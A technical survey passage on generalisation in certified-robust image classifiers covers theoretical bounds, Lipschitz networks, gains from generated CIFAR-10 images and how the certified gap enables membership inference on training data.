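The generalisation bound for a linear classifier can depend on the input dimension $d$. Let the classifier's score be $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2\le1$. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the true class's score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which reaches $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ when all $d$ weights have equal magnitude. For centred CIFAR-10 images, the Rademacher complexity of the clean scores is at most $14/\sqrt n$, and the adversary adds at most about $0.4\,\varepsilon\sqrt d/\sqrt n$. At radius 8/255 this added term is $0.7/\sqrt n$, or 5% of the clean bound, so the dimension adds little to the bound for a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. The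 factor $\sqrt d$ disappears if the perturbation is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm or the weights are limited in the $\ell_1$ norm.

Khim and Loh (2018) and Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) extended Rademacher complexity to adversarial losses at about the same time. According to *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), Yin and colleagues' paper, *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, shows that bounds on robust generalisation must depend on the dimension unless the problem has additional structure.

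Networks with several layers are harder to analyse. A standard proof removes one layer at a time while the inputs stay fixed, but under attack the worst input changes whenever the weights change. One way to avoid this problem is to bound a relaxed loss, which replaces the search for the worst input with an explicit formula, such as the one from interval bounds, that is never below the true worst-case loss.

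*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that a bound on a relaxed loss cannot bound the gap in true robust loss. The reason is that such a theorem gives

$$\text{robust loss}_{\text{new}}\le\text{relaxed loss}_{\text{new}}\le\text{relaxed loss}_{\text{train}}+\text{penalty}.$$

This limits robust loss on new points, but if the relaxation is loose on the training points, their true robust loss could be much lower than their relaxed loss. This looseness is not a problem for certified accuracy, because the certified gap is itself a gap in a relaxed loss. The same paper reports a gap of about 20 points in robust accuracy for improved adversarially trained networks, with roughly 80% on training points and 60% on test points. A useful bound for such networks would have to be about 20 points.

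### Convergence with unlimited data

Béthune and colleagues prove that overfitting disappears for Lipschitz networks as the training set grows without limit. For inputs in a bounded region and a loss that is itself Lipschitz, the lowest training loss among 1-Lipschitz functions converges to their lowest expected loss. They prove this by showing that the largest difference between training loss and expected loss across these functions tends to zero. Unconstrained networks have no such guarantee, because for any number of training points, some unconstrained network has a training loss close to zero and an arbitrarily high expected loss.

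The result extends to certified accuracy through the ramp loss, which is Lipschitz for any fixed $\gamma$. With enough data, certified accuracy on new points at radius $\varepsilon$ therefore can't be much lower than certified training accuracy at a slightly larger radius.

But the theorem gives no rate of convergence. A Lipschitz function's value at one point tightly constrains only its values nearby. To constrain the function tightly everywhere, a training set needs a point in nearly every small ball that contains data. The table shows how many $\ell_\infty$ balls it takes to cover the cube $[0,1]^d$. A ball of radius 0.25 is a cube of side 0.5, so covering the whole cube takes $2^d$ of them.

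| Dimensions | Balls of radius 0.25 | Balls of radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 million |
| 28 | 268 million | $3.7\times10^{19}$ |
| 3,072 | about $10^{925}$ | about $10^{2147}$ |

In more than 15 dimensions, 50,000 points are too few to put one in each ball of radius 0.25. Photographs occupy only a small part of the cube, but even in the 28 dimensions that Prach and Lampert estimated for CIFAR-10, there are over 5,000 balls for each training image.

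More and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of the robust squared loss over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. For $n$ training points in $d \geq 3$ dimensions, the leading term of their bound is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. Halving this term takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is about 268 million times as much in 28 dimensions.

Béthune and colleagues also bound the VC dimension of 1-Lipschitz classifiers that abstain whenever the score is within $m$ of zero. In a two-class problem, the predictions these classifiers do make are the ones certified at radius $m$. The bound does not depend on the architecture, and they conclude that such networks can be as large as desired without a risk of overfitting, provided $m$ is suitable. But the bound grows exponentially with the input dimension. For the cube $[0,1]^{3072}$ and $m=36/255$, even their lower bound on the VC dimension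 exceeds $10^{5000}$, so the guarantee applies only to training sets far larger than anyone could collect. With a training set of ordinary size, their random-label network overfitted badly at this radius.

These rates apply to the whole class of Lipschitz functions. Trained networks certify most CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, so training evidently finds functions that generalise much better than the worst in the class.

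### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy training data smoothly. Fitting $n$ labels takes roughly $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes at least on the order of $nd$ parameters, as More and colleagues summarise the law, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. The law assumes that the model fits the training labels more closely than their noise level and that the inputs are isoperimetric, meaning roughly that a Lipschitz function of a random input rarely strays far from its average. It does not cover how the model performs on new points.

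Wu, Huang and Zhang later proved a version for any distribution on a bounded region, in which the Lipschitz constant must grow at least like $n^{1/d}$. The typical distance between neighbouring points shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, and noisy labels can differ between close neighbours, so the function must become steeper to fit them. For 50,000 points, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.5 in 28 dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072.

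Bubeck and Sellke described the link between their law and robust generalisation as an open problem, and More and colleagues claim to connect the two. They use squared loss, with labels and outputs between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of the label noise, $\hat R$ the clean training loss, and $K$ the Lipschitz constant. No function can have an expected loss below $\sigma^2$. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $K\varepsilon$, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+K\varepsilon)^2$. Therefore

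$$\text{robust gap}\ge\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+K\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\hat R=0.01$ and $K\varepsilon=0.1$, the gap in robust loss is at least 0.21. At radius zero the same formula gives 0.24. The inequality shows that a clean gap caused by fitting noise carries over to the robust loss, but it doesn't explain why the robust gap should be larger than the clean one.

More and colleagues compare this lower limit with the upper limit from Rademacher complexity and conclude that $K$ must still grow like $n^{1/d}$. In a second version, they consider only functions with a small expected robust loss. The resulting lower bound on $K$ depends on the perturbation radius, which they interpret as a change in the order of the law. At a fixed radius, however, this bound levels off at around $1/\varepsilon$ as $n$ grows. The functions it covers also belong to the full class, so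 the first bound still applies to them. The second bound is weaker, but it does not show that these functions can be less steep. More and colleagues report no experiments and leave the losses used for classification to future work.

In classification, the corresponding limit is the Bayes error. If a network certifies every training point with its given label, its certified gap must be at least the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error at about 3 to 5 points for CIFAR-10, much less than the 31-point gap of Prach and Lampert's network.

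### Training against perturbations and sampling error

Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss on the training points, without allowing for new points being different. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (*Certified Robust Neural Networks*, 2023) split its expected generalisation gap in loss into two parts. The first is the gap ordinary training would have on the attacked training data. The second, which is never negative, measures how much the trained network's loss depends on which network the attack was designed against. They take this as evidence that adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training. But the first part is defined on attacked data, so the result does not compare the robust gap with the gap of a network trained on clean images. The proof also needs a condition that holds for convex losses but may fail for neural networks.

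Their remedy is to minimise the highest expected loss over a set of distributions that might have produced the training data. The set allows for perturbed inputs, for corruption of up to a share $\alpha$ of the training points, and for sampling error. Without corruption, the objective is

$$\max_{\mathcal D'}\big\{\mathbb E_{\mathcal D'}[\text{worst-case loss}]:\ \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal D_n,\mathcal D')\le r\big\},$$

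where $\mathcal D_n$ gives equal weight to every training point and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much $\mathcal D'$ departs from it. At $r=0$ this is adversarial training. A positive $r$ shifts weight towards the points with the highest loss, and can add some weight at the worst possible input.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $r=0.1$. If the network fails on 10% of the training points, the objective is about 28%. If it fails on none of them but fails on some other input, the objective is still $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%.

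Bennouna and colleagues prove that their objective is at least the expected loss under attack with probability $1-e^{-rn+O(1)}$, for all parameter settings at once. The $O(1)$ term hides a problem. In the finite-sample version, the chance of failure is at most

$$\left(\frac4\eta\right)^{N(\eta)}e^{-rn},$$

where $N(\eta)$ is the number of balls of radius $\eta$ needed to cover the space of possible data. For $r=0.1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\eta=0.25$, this is below 1 only if $N(\eta)$ is at most about 1,800. Even ignoring the labels, a cube with more than ten dimensions needs more balls than that. The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be at least $\eta$, so here the objective would have to allow for a quarter of the training points being corrupt. Like the convergence theorem for Lipschitz networks, it promises nothing about CIFAR-10 at its actual size.

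The training method may still help in practice. Bennouna and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 and measured their percentage test error under a PGD attack.

| Training method | Last epoch | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 53.9 | 46.8 |
| TRADES, which also penalises changes in output under attack | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| Their method | 49.6 | 47.8 |

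Their method greatly reduces the rise in test error late in training. Stopping ordinary adversarial training early gives an even lower error, 46.9%, but they argue that early stopping may be unreliable on practical datasets.

They also tested the method on a random quarter of the training images, with attacks of $\ell_2$ length 0.1. Averaged over ten trials, its error was 33.0%, compared with 33.8% for adversarial training. The difference was larger when they also gave a tenth of the training images wrong labels, with an error of 36.6% for the method and 40.6% for adversarial training.

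"Certified" in the title refers to the bound on expected loss, and the method does not certify individual images. Training uses PGD to estimate each worst-case loss, which can make the computed objective too low for the theorem to apply. Still, in the experiments that combined subsampling, wrong labels and attacks, only this method had a training loss above the measured test loss with high probability.

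### A confidence interval from held-out points

Held-out test points give a much tighter guarantee. The network is fixed before it is evaluated on them, so the bound does not have to cover the other networks that training could have produced. Each point either counts towards certified accuracy or does not, so the total follows a binomial distribution.

If a verifier certifies 6,500 of 10,000 test images with the correct label, the standard error is

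$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{10{,}000}}\approx0.48\text{ percentage points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval is $65\%\pm1.96\times0.48$, or about 64.1% to 65.9%. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the normal approximation used here and gives a slightly wider interval, from 63.6% to 66.4%. Neither calculation depends on the network's size, its Lipschitz constant or the dimension of the images. Both assume that future images resemble the test images.

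Widening the interval can also account for choosing between several networks. To cover 100 networks at once with 95% confidence, each network needs a 99.95% interval, which extends about 1.7 points on either side. A researcher could then pick the network with the best test result, and its interval would still be valid.

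## More data, generated images and regularisation

Researchers can find out how much more data a real network needs by running experiments that remove images from the training set or add new ones, but not from generalisation bounds.

### Certified accuracy as the training set grows

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They kept computation constant by training for more epochs on smaller subsets, so a network with a tenth of the images saw each one ten times as often. Each doubling of the training set raised certified test accuracy at $\ell_2$ radius 36/255 by about 5 percentage points.

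Extra computation alone had much less effect. With the training set fixed, each doubling of the number of epochs helped less than the one before.

The results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggest that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the number of training images grows. On CIFAR-100, it starts near chance and barely rises at first. On MNIST, it levels off as it approaches 100%. Between these extremes, it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of images. The network reaches 62% with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the line continued from there, reaching 90% would take about 2.4 million photographs. The true number is probably higher, because the curve flattens near the top.

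Prach and Lampert offer two tentative explanations for the logarithm. In one, they assume that the result at a test image depends on only a few training images, such as its nearest neighbours. When a training set doubles, the nearest image has an even chance of being a new one, however large the set was. Each doubling therefore gives the same share of test images a closer neighbour.

The other explanation uses the distance to the nearest training image, which shrinks like $n^{-1/28}$ on CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of training images $n$ reduces this distance by about 2.4%, for example from 9.9 to 9.7. Over a limited range, such a slow decline looks linear in $\log n$. Lipschitz networks also did better on average at test images with a nearby training image, at least when distance was measured by angle. Neither explanation predicts the size of the 5-point step.

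### Adding generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training images, so larger training sets need another source. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which raised the certified accuracy of a smoothed classifier by about 5 points. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2021 that adversarial training also benefits from generated images, even if the generator was trained only on the original training set.

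Altstidl and colleagues tested whether this works for certified networks, using images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% generated, so the generated images didn't lengthen training. The number of generated images available ranged from 50,000 to 10 million.

The table gives results for four Lipschitz architectures. SortNet and the $\ell_\infty$-distance network limit the Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and their results are for radius 8/255. The results for LOT, which uses orthogonal convolutions, and GloroNet, a LiResNet trained with GloRo, are for the $\ell_2$ norm at radius 36/255. All figures are certified test accuracies in per cent, for the largest version of each network and the longest training.

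| Network | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$-distance network | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
| SortNet with dropout | 39.05 | 40.70 | 40.23 | 40.65 |
| SortNet without dropout | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| LOT | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

Generated images helped every network, but in the same study they made the interval-based method MTL-IBP worse. SortNet without dropout gained 5.28 points, partly because its starting point was weak. The best SortNet trained only on real images, with dropout and 3,000 epochs, reached 39.72%, and using generated images improved on that by about 2 points. LOT gained 4.66 points.

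On CIFAR-100, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28% and LOT's from 32.92% to 36.56%. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of up to one percentage point may be due to the random seed.

LOT gained 4.5 points from a million generated images, far less than a million new photographs would add at 5 points per doubling. Going from 50,000 to 1.05 million images is 4.4 doublings, which would add about 22 points. The shortfall may not be entirely due to the images being generated, because the 500,000 unlabelled photographs were real and also added only about 5 points, though at a larger radius and with a different method.

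### Why the gains level off

For most of the networks, the differences between training with 1, 5 and 10 million generated images are smaller than the variation between seeds. Prach and Lampert also found diminishing returns when they added up to a million generated images to the training data of Lipschitz networks of fixed size. They trained for 3,000 epochs regardless of the size of the training set, so training on larger sets also used more computation. By contrast, their estimates for randomised smoothing kept improving.

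Adversarial training keeps improving with more generated images for longer than certified training does. Altstidl and colleagues cite results from Gowal and colleagues in which going from 1 million to 100 million generated images raised robust accuracy by 2.65 points for one network and 2.52 for another. If each tenfold increase contributed equally, it would add about 1.3 points. The certified networks in the table gained at most 0.1 points from the same tenfold increase. The contrast seems real, but it's only slightly larger than the effect of a different seed. A network can also be hard to attack without being certifiable, as Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

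The plateau may be due to training too briefly to make use of more images, but SortNet trained ten times as long as LOT and gained nothing from them either. LOT trained for 600 epochs with 35,000 generated images in each, or 21 million in total. It used each image about 21 times when 1 million were available and about twice when 10 million were. Random cropping and flipping already make the repeats differ, so the extra images may have added little variety. SortNet used each image about 210 times with 1 million available and about 21 times with 10 million.

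Altstidl and colleagues suggest that the convergence theorem of Béthune and colleagues could explain the plateau, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't explain why the gains stop at a million images. They also mention that Bayes error limits certified accuracy. That limit applies to every classifier, and later Lipschitz networks have reached 81.7% at the same radius on the same test set, so it can't be what kept LOT at 69%.

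A better explanation is that these networks are limited in how well they fit their training data. Once little overfitting remains, any further gain must come from fitting the data better, by training longer or using a larger network. When Altstidl and colleagues extended LOT's training from 200 to 600 epochs, its certified accuracy stayed at about 64.5% without generated images but rose from 67.6% to 69.1% with them. Enlarging GloroNet from its smallest to its largest version added 1.1 points without generated images and 1.5 with them.

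### The clean gap as a predictor

Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy improved most where the generalisation gap shrank most, and that enough generated data mostly eliminated the gap. They fitted a line relating the two for each architecture. The slopes were similar, except for the $\ell_\infty$-distance network, but the intercepts differed. They conclude that a large gap in a network trained only on real images indicates room for improvement.

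The gap they report is in clean accuracy. They did not report certified accuracy on the training set, so it is unknown whether the certified gap also closed, as it can be large even when the clean gap is zero.

The clean gap can also narrow without any improvement in clean test accuracy. Generated images lowered the clean test accuracy of SortNet without dropout from 56.1% to about 54.4% at 3,000 epochs, so any reduction in its clean gap must have come from lower training accuracy.

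### When a larger gap is useful

When Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet for 3,000 epochs on only real images, removing dropout raised the clean gap from 4.16 to 12.89 points. Clean test accuracy rose from 53.38% to 56.09%, but certified test accuracy fell from 39.72% to 37.44% because the network classified fewer new images correctly with a large enough margin to certify them.

With generated images, removing dropout has the opposite effect on certified accuracy:

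| Epochs | Generated images | Certified with dropout | Certified without dropout | Change from removing dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | none | 39.72 | 37.44 | −2.28 |
| 3,000 | 1 million | 41.23 | 41.51 | +0.28 |
| 3,000 | 5 million | 40.35 | 41.71 | +1.36 |
| 3,000 | 10 million | 41.32 | 41.41 | +0.09 |
| 6,000 | none | 39.05 | 36.50 | −2.55 |
| 6,000 | 1 million | 40.70 | 41.76 | +1.06 |
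| 6,000 | 5 million | 40.23 | 41.52 | +1.29 |
| 6,000 | 10 million | 40.65 | 41.78 | +1.13 |

All six differences are positive, though several are small enough to be due to chance. In both comparisons without generated images, the difference is negative, by more than 2 points.

A smaller gap therefore does not always mean a better network. Dropout narrows the gap largely by preventing the network from fitting its training images closely. With only 50,000 images, this is worthwhile, because a closer fit would include details peculiar to those images. With a million more, a closer fit captures more of what all the images have in common, and dropout mainly wastes capacity. A researcher who chose the architecture with the smallest clean gap on real images would have picked the one that benefits less from generated data.

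Regularisation can also act directly on the margins. Certificate regularisation, for example, subtracts a multiple of each positive margin from the cross-entropy loss, so that larger margins keep lowering the loss. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* argues that the gradient of this term is discontinuous and can dominate the rest of the loss. It also argues that Lipschitz networks have limited complexity, which makes a margin-based training loss hard to minimise. It proposes a replacement loss with an annealing mechanism meant to increase the margin at most points.

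### More correct predictions or larger radii

Certified accuracy is the product of clean accuracy and the share of correct predictions that have a certificate, so an increase in either factor can raise it. Altstidl and colleagues counted the outcomes for the 10,000 test images under their best networks trained with and without generated data. The SortNet counts differ from the accuracies above by up to half a percentage point.

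| Test images | SortNet, real only | SortNet, with generated | LOT, real only | LOT, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 3,696 | 4,154 | 6,453 | 6,905 |
| Correct, not certified | 1,933 | 1,322 | 1,268 | 1,237 |
| Wrong, not certified | 3,104 | 2,451 | 1,419 | 1,191 |
| Wrong, but certified | 1,267 | 2,073 | 860 | 667 |

LOT improved mainly by making more correct predictions. Its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.4%, while the share of its correct predictions that were certified rose only from 83.6% to 84.8%. SortNet's improvement came entirely from larger certified radii, since its clean accuracy fell from 56.3% to 54.8% while the share of its correct predictions that were certified rose from 65.7% to 75.9%.

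The published counts also show how each image's result changed from one network to the other, and here the two cases look more alike. In both, about 350 of the net gain of roughly 450 certified images came from images that the first network had already classified correctly without a certificate. With LOT, however, a net 321 images moved from wrong to correct but uncertified, which suggests that generated data raised the true class's lead on both easy and hard images. With SortNet, a net 257 moved from correct but uncertified to wrong, and its scores became more decisive whether they were right or wrong.

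Users see the certificate but don't know the correct label, so it matters to them how often certified predictions are wrong. The share of SortNet's certified test predictions that were wrong rose from 26% to 33%, while LOT's fell from 12% to 9%. Certified accuracy rose by about the same amount in both networks, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

Altstidl and colleagues also found that many test images had certified radii well beyond the target. They suggest using a smaller radius in training for images that are already robust enough, which could leave more capacity for the others.

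### How images made from the same photographs can help

Generated images contain no information about the world beyond the 50,000 photographs and the assumptions built into the generator. They would not help in the theoretical problems described earlier. For the two Gaussian clouds, the averaging classifier depends only on the average of the training examples. A generator fitted to those examples would produce new clouds centred on the same average, so the classifier would not change. In the hypercube problem, a generator could only assign labels to unseen corners at random, and would be wrong half the time.

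They can help only if ordinary training fails to use everything in the photographs. An experiment by Hu and colleagues in 2024 indicates that it does fail. They varied the mix of real and generated images in each training batch for a Lipschitz network and measured certified test accuracy at 36/255, in per cent:

| Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
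| 1 : 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 : 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained only on generated images beat the one trained only on real photographs by 6.2 points, although the generator was trained on those same photographs. Hu and colleagues did introduce some outside information by removing the fifth of the generated images whose labels a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images scored as least plausible. However, this filter added only 0.4 points in their 1:1 comparison on CIFAR-10, and Altstidl and colleagues, who used no filter, also found that generated images worked better than real ones.

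It is less clear which problem the generated images correct. Hu and colleagues, who see underfitting as the main problem, argue that a Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity on outliers and images close to the boundary between classes. The faster rise in training accuracy suggests that generated images are easier to classify on average. On this account, adding them lowers the share of hard examples and frees capacity for a robust boundary. The improvement from 1 : 1 to 1 : 3 fits this explanation. The result with generated images alone fits less well, since that mix contains the fewest hard photographs but did worse than 1 : 3. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but it may instead come from differences between generated and real images.

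Altstidl and colleagues found the largest gains in networks with large clean gaps, which suggests that generated images mainly prevent overfitting. Removing the hardest photographs without adding any images would help to show whether the problem is too little data or hard examples that waste capacity. Certified test accuracy should fall in the first case and rise in the second.

Better coverage of the space between photographs is unlikely to be the whole answer. Even if a million generated images were as varied as real ones, adding them would reduce the distance to the nearest training image by only about 10%, from 9.9 to about 8.9, which is still more than 60 times the radius of 36/255.

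### Generated data in larger networks

Later Lipschitz networks gain more from extra images than those of Altstidl and colleagues. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results with and without the filtered images from 2024. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
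| BRONet, 68 million parameters | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

For both networks, the gain grows with the radius. BRONet's clean accuracy rose by 5.6 points, and its certified accuracy rose by 7.7, 10.2 and 12.0 points at the three radii. The difference between its clean and certified test accuracy at 108/255 narrowed from 39.1 to 32.7 points. The part of the certified gap that clean accuracy can't explain therefore shrank too, unless the difference narrowed as much on the training images.

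Generated images also make larger networks more useful. Without them, quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters reduced certified accuracy at 108/255. With them, doubling its size again raised certified accuracy at every radius, by 2.5 points at 36/255 and by less than 1 point at the two larger radii.

The choice of layer matters less than the data. Hu and colleagues list results for seven ways of limiting the Lipschitz constant, all using networks with 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images. Their certified accuracies at 36/255 range from 76.4% to 78.3%, a spread of 1.9 points. LOT, the lowest of the seven, is still 7 points above the best LOT network of Altstidl and colleagues, though the training set-up and network size also differ.

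On ImageNet, which already has over a million training photographs, generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%, less than half its gain on CIFAR-10.

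## What the certified gap reveals about training-set membership

The certified gap also matters to the people whose data was used for training, because it may let an outsider find out which records were in the training set. Song and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on its patients' records. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that this person was a patient there.

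### The membership game

Membership inference can be described as a game. A fair coin decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set (a member) or from the test set (a non-member). The record consists of an image and its correct label. The attacker may examine the network and must then guess which set the record came from. The attack's accuracy is

$$A=\tfrac12P(\text{guess “member”}\mid\text{member})+\tfrac12P(\text{guess “non-member”}\mid\text{non-member}).$$

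An attacker with accuracy $A$ has an advantage of $2A-1$, which is 0 for random guessing (50% accuracy) and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

A simple strategy is to guess "member" whenever the network classifies the image correctly and the verifier certifies it. The first probability above is then certified accuracy on the training set, and the second is one minus certified accuracy on the test set. Therefore

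$$A=\frac12+\frac{\text{certified gap}}2,$$

and the advantage equals the certified gap. For Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 network, with its certified gap of 31 points, this guess would be right 65.5% of the time.

At radius zero, the strategy is to guess "member" whenever the prediction is correct, and its advantage equals the clean gap. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021) call this the baseline attack, credit it to Yeom and colleagues, and define advantage as $A-\frac12$, half the value used here.

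Members and non-members are equally common in the game, which is rarely true outside an experiment. The IBP network for Yale Face certifies 89.6% of training images and 36.8% of test images. In the balanced game, 71% of the images it certifies are members. If only one candidate image in a hundred were a member, this share would fall to 2.4%.

### Attacking three certified networks

Song and colleagues tested a stronger attack on their certified networks. For each image, the verifier computes the verified confidence, a lower bound on the network's probability for the correct label over all perturbations within the radius. The attacker guesses "member" if this bound exceeds a threshold. The table compares the attack's accuracy on Yale Face with the accuracy expected from the certified gap. It also includes simpler attacks that use the network's confidence on the original image or on an image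 altered by PGD. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Predicted from certified gap | Verified confidence | Confidence under PGD | Confidence on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.4 | 76.05 | 66.28 | 60.45 |
| Dual method | 63.8 | 64.48 | 60.40 | 55.90 |
| Abstract interpretation | 62.6 | 67.05 | 65.64 | 65.11 |
| Ordinary training | – | – | 54.27 | 55.85 |

The prediction is within a percentage point of the measured accuracy for IBP and the dual method. The best attack on the IBP network has an advantage of 52.1 points, about 4.5 times the 11.7 points for the ordinary network. Most of the IBP advantage comes from the verified bounds, since the network's confidence on the original images gives only 20.9 points.

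For abstract interpretation, the attack is 4.4 points more accurate than predicted. An attacker can learn more from confidence than from a certificate by choosing the threshold. A certificate only separates images with a positive worst-case margin from the rest, and this network certifies just 43% of its training images. Among the images without a certificate, members may tend to have higher verified confidence than non-members, which an attacker can exploit with a lower threshold.

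In an extreme case, a network's confidence can fully reveal which images it was trained on even though its certificates give no information about membership. Suppose every training image has a worst-case margin of 5 and every test image has a worst-case margin of 1. The verifier certifies all of them, so the certified gap is zero, but a margin threshold of 3 separates the training images from the test images.

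For IBP, the attack was slightly less accurate than predicted. The two figures come from the same images, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that with more than two classes, no single confidence threshold reproduces the certificate exactly. Under interval bounds, the verified confidence is

$$\frac1{1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-m_i}},$$

where the $m_i$ are the worst-case margins, all of which are positive at a certified image. With 38 people to choose from, an image that barely earns a certificate can have a verified confidence anywhere from about 3%, if all 37 margins are near zero, to about 50%, if only one is.

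The measured accuracies are also slightly optimistic, because Song and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. An attacker would have to estimate it, for example by training similar "shadow" networks. With 1,900 training and 514 test images, the best threshold would on average reach about 51.6% even if members and non-members had the same confidence distribution. This effect explains part of the ordinary network's 55.85% but very little of the IBP network's 76.05%.

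A successful guess in this experiment reveals less than it would in the hospital example. The same people appear in both the training and test sets, so the attacker learns whether a particular photograph was in the training set, not whether a particular person was. To measure the risk of revealing a person's membership, the test set would have to show people who are absent from the training set.

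### Networks that reveal little

Song and colleagues write that all six robust training methods they tested, including the three certified ones, increase the risk of membership inference. Their results for Fashion-MNIST are an exception. The best attack on each certified network was right between 50.6% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the ordinary network. The certified networks fit their training images poorly and have certified gaps of only 0.3 to 5 points. The 50.6% figure, for the dual method, could be due to chance, since choosing the best threshold on this many images can produce such a figure without leakage.

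Song and colleagues trained the small CIFAR-10 networks with the dual method on a fifth of the images, and these networks fit their training set much better. The table gives attack accuracies in per cent and the certified gap in percentage points.

| Radius ($\times$ 1/255) | Certified gap | Predicted from certified gap | Verified confidence | Confidence under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31.8 | 65.9 | 76.04 | 76.18 |
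| 0.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 77.09 | 77.36 |
| 0.75 | 45.1 | 72.6 | 78.20 | 78.50 |
| 1 | 47.9 | 73.9 | 77.16 | 77.05 |
| 1.25 | 48.7 | 74.3 | 75.41 | 75.10 |
| 1.5 | 46.0 | 73.0 | 72.69 | 72.29 |

Attack accuracy peaks at a radius of 0.75/255, while the certified gap peaks at 1.25/255. The attack on verified confidence beats the prediction by 10 points at the smallest radius but has no advantage at the largest. A plausible reason is that a larger radius makes the training images harder to fit, so the network becomes less confident on them and their confidence overlaps more with that of test images. The loss of certificates on test images would outweigh this effect up to 0.75/255, but not beyond it.

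Most of the membership leakage in these networks comes from the small training set, since a membership-inference attack on the ordinary network is already right 71.5% of the time. Certified training raises the attack's accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, and by only about 1 point at radius 1.5/255.

Closing the gap protects training-set members even when the gap closes only because training accuracy falls. For example, Song and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, which reduced the gap in accuracy under PGD attack from 28.9 to 2.9 points. The guessing rule also works with this gap if the attacker guesses "member" whenever PGD fails. It predicts that membership-inference accuracy falls from 64.4% to 51.5%, and the accuracy measured with their PGD-based inference attack fell from 64.5% to 51.5%.

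Li, Li and Ribeiro propose a defence based on this principle. During training, they deliberately lower training accuracy towards validation accuracy by penalising differences between the network's outputs on the training set and on a separate validation set. They also train on blends of images to limit the loss of test accuracy.

### The clean gap as a rule of thumb

Li, Li and Ribeiro compared the baseline attack with stronger ones on ordinary networks. In every setting except MNIST, the best attack had less than 1.5 times the baseline's advantage. They concluded that the clean gap is an excellent estimate of a network's vulnerability to existing attacks.

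Song and colleagues' tables provide the data to test this rule on certified networks. The next table divides the best attack's advantage by each gap. It omits two Fashion-MNIST networks because their gaps, which are below one point, are too small to give reliable ratios.

| Network | Best advantage (points) | Divided by clean gap | Divided by certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, IBP | 52.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
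| Yale Face, dual method | 29.0 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Yale Face, abstract interpretation | 34.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IBP | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 subset, 0.25/255 | 52.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 subset, 0.75/255 | 57.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 subset, 1.5/255 | 45.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

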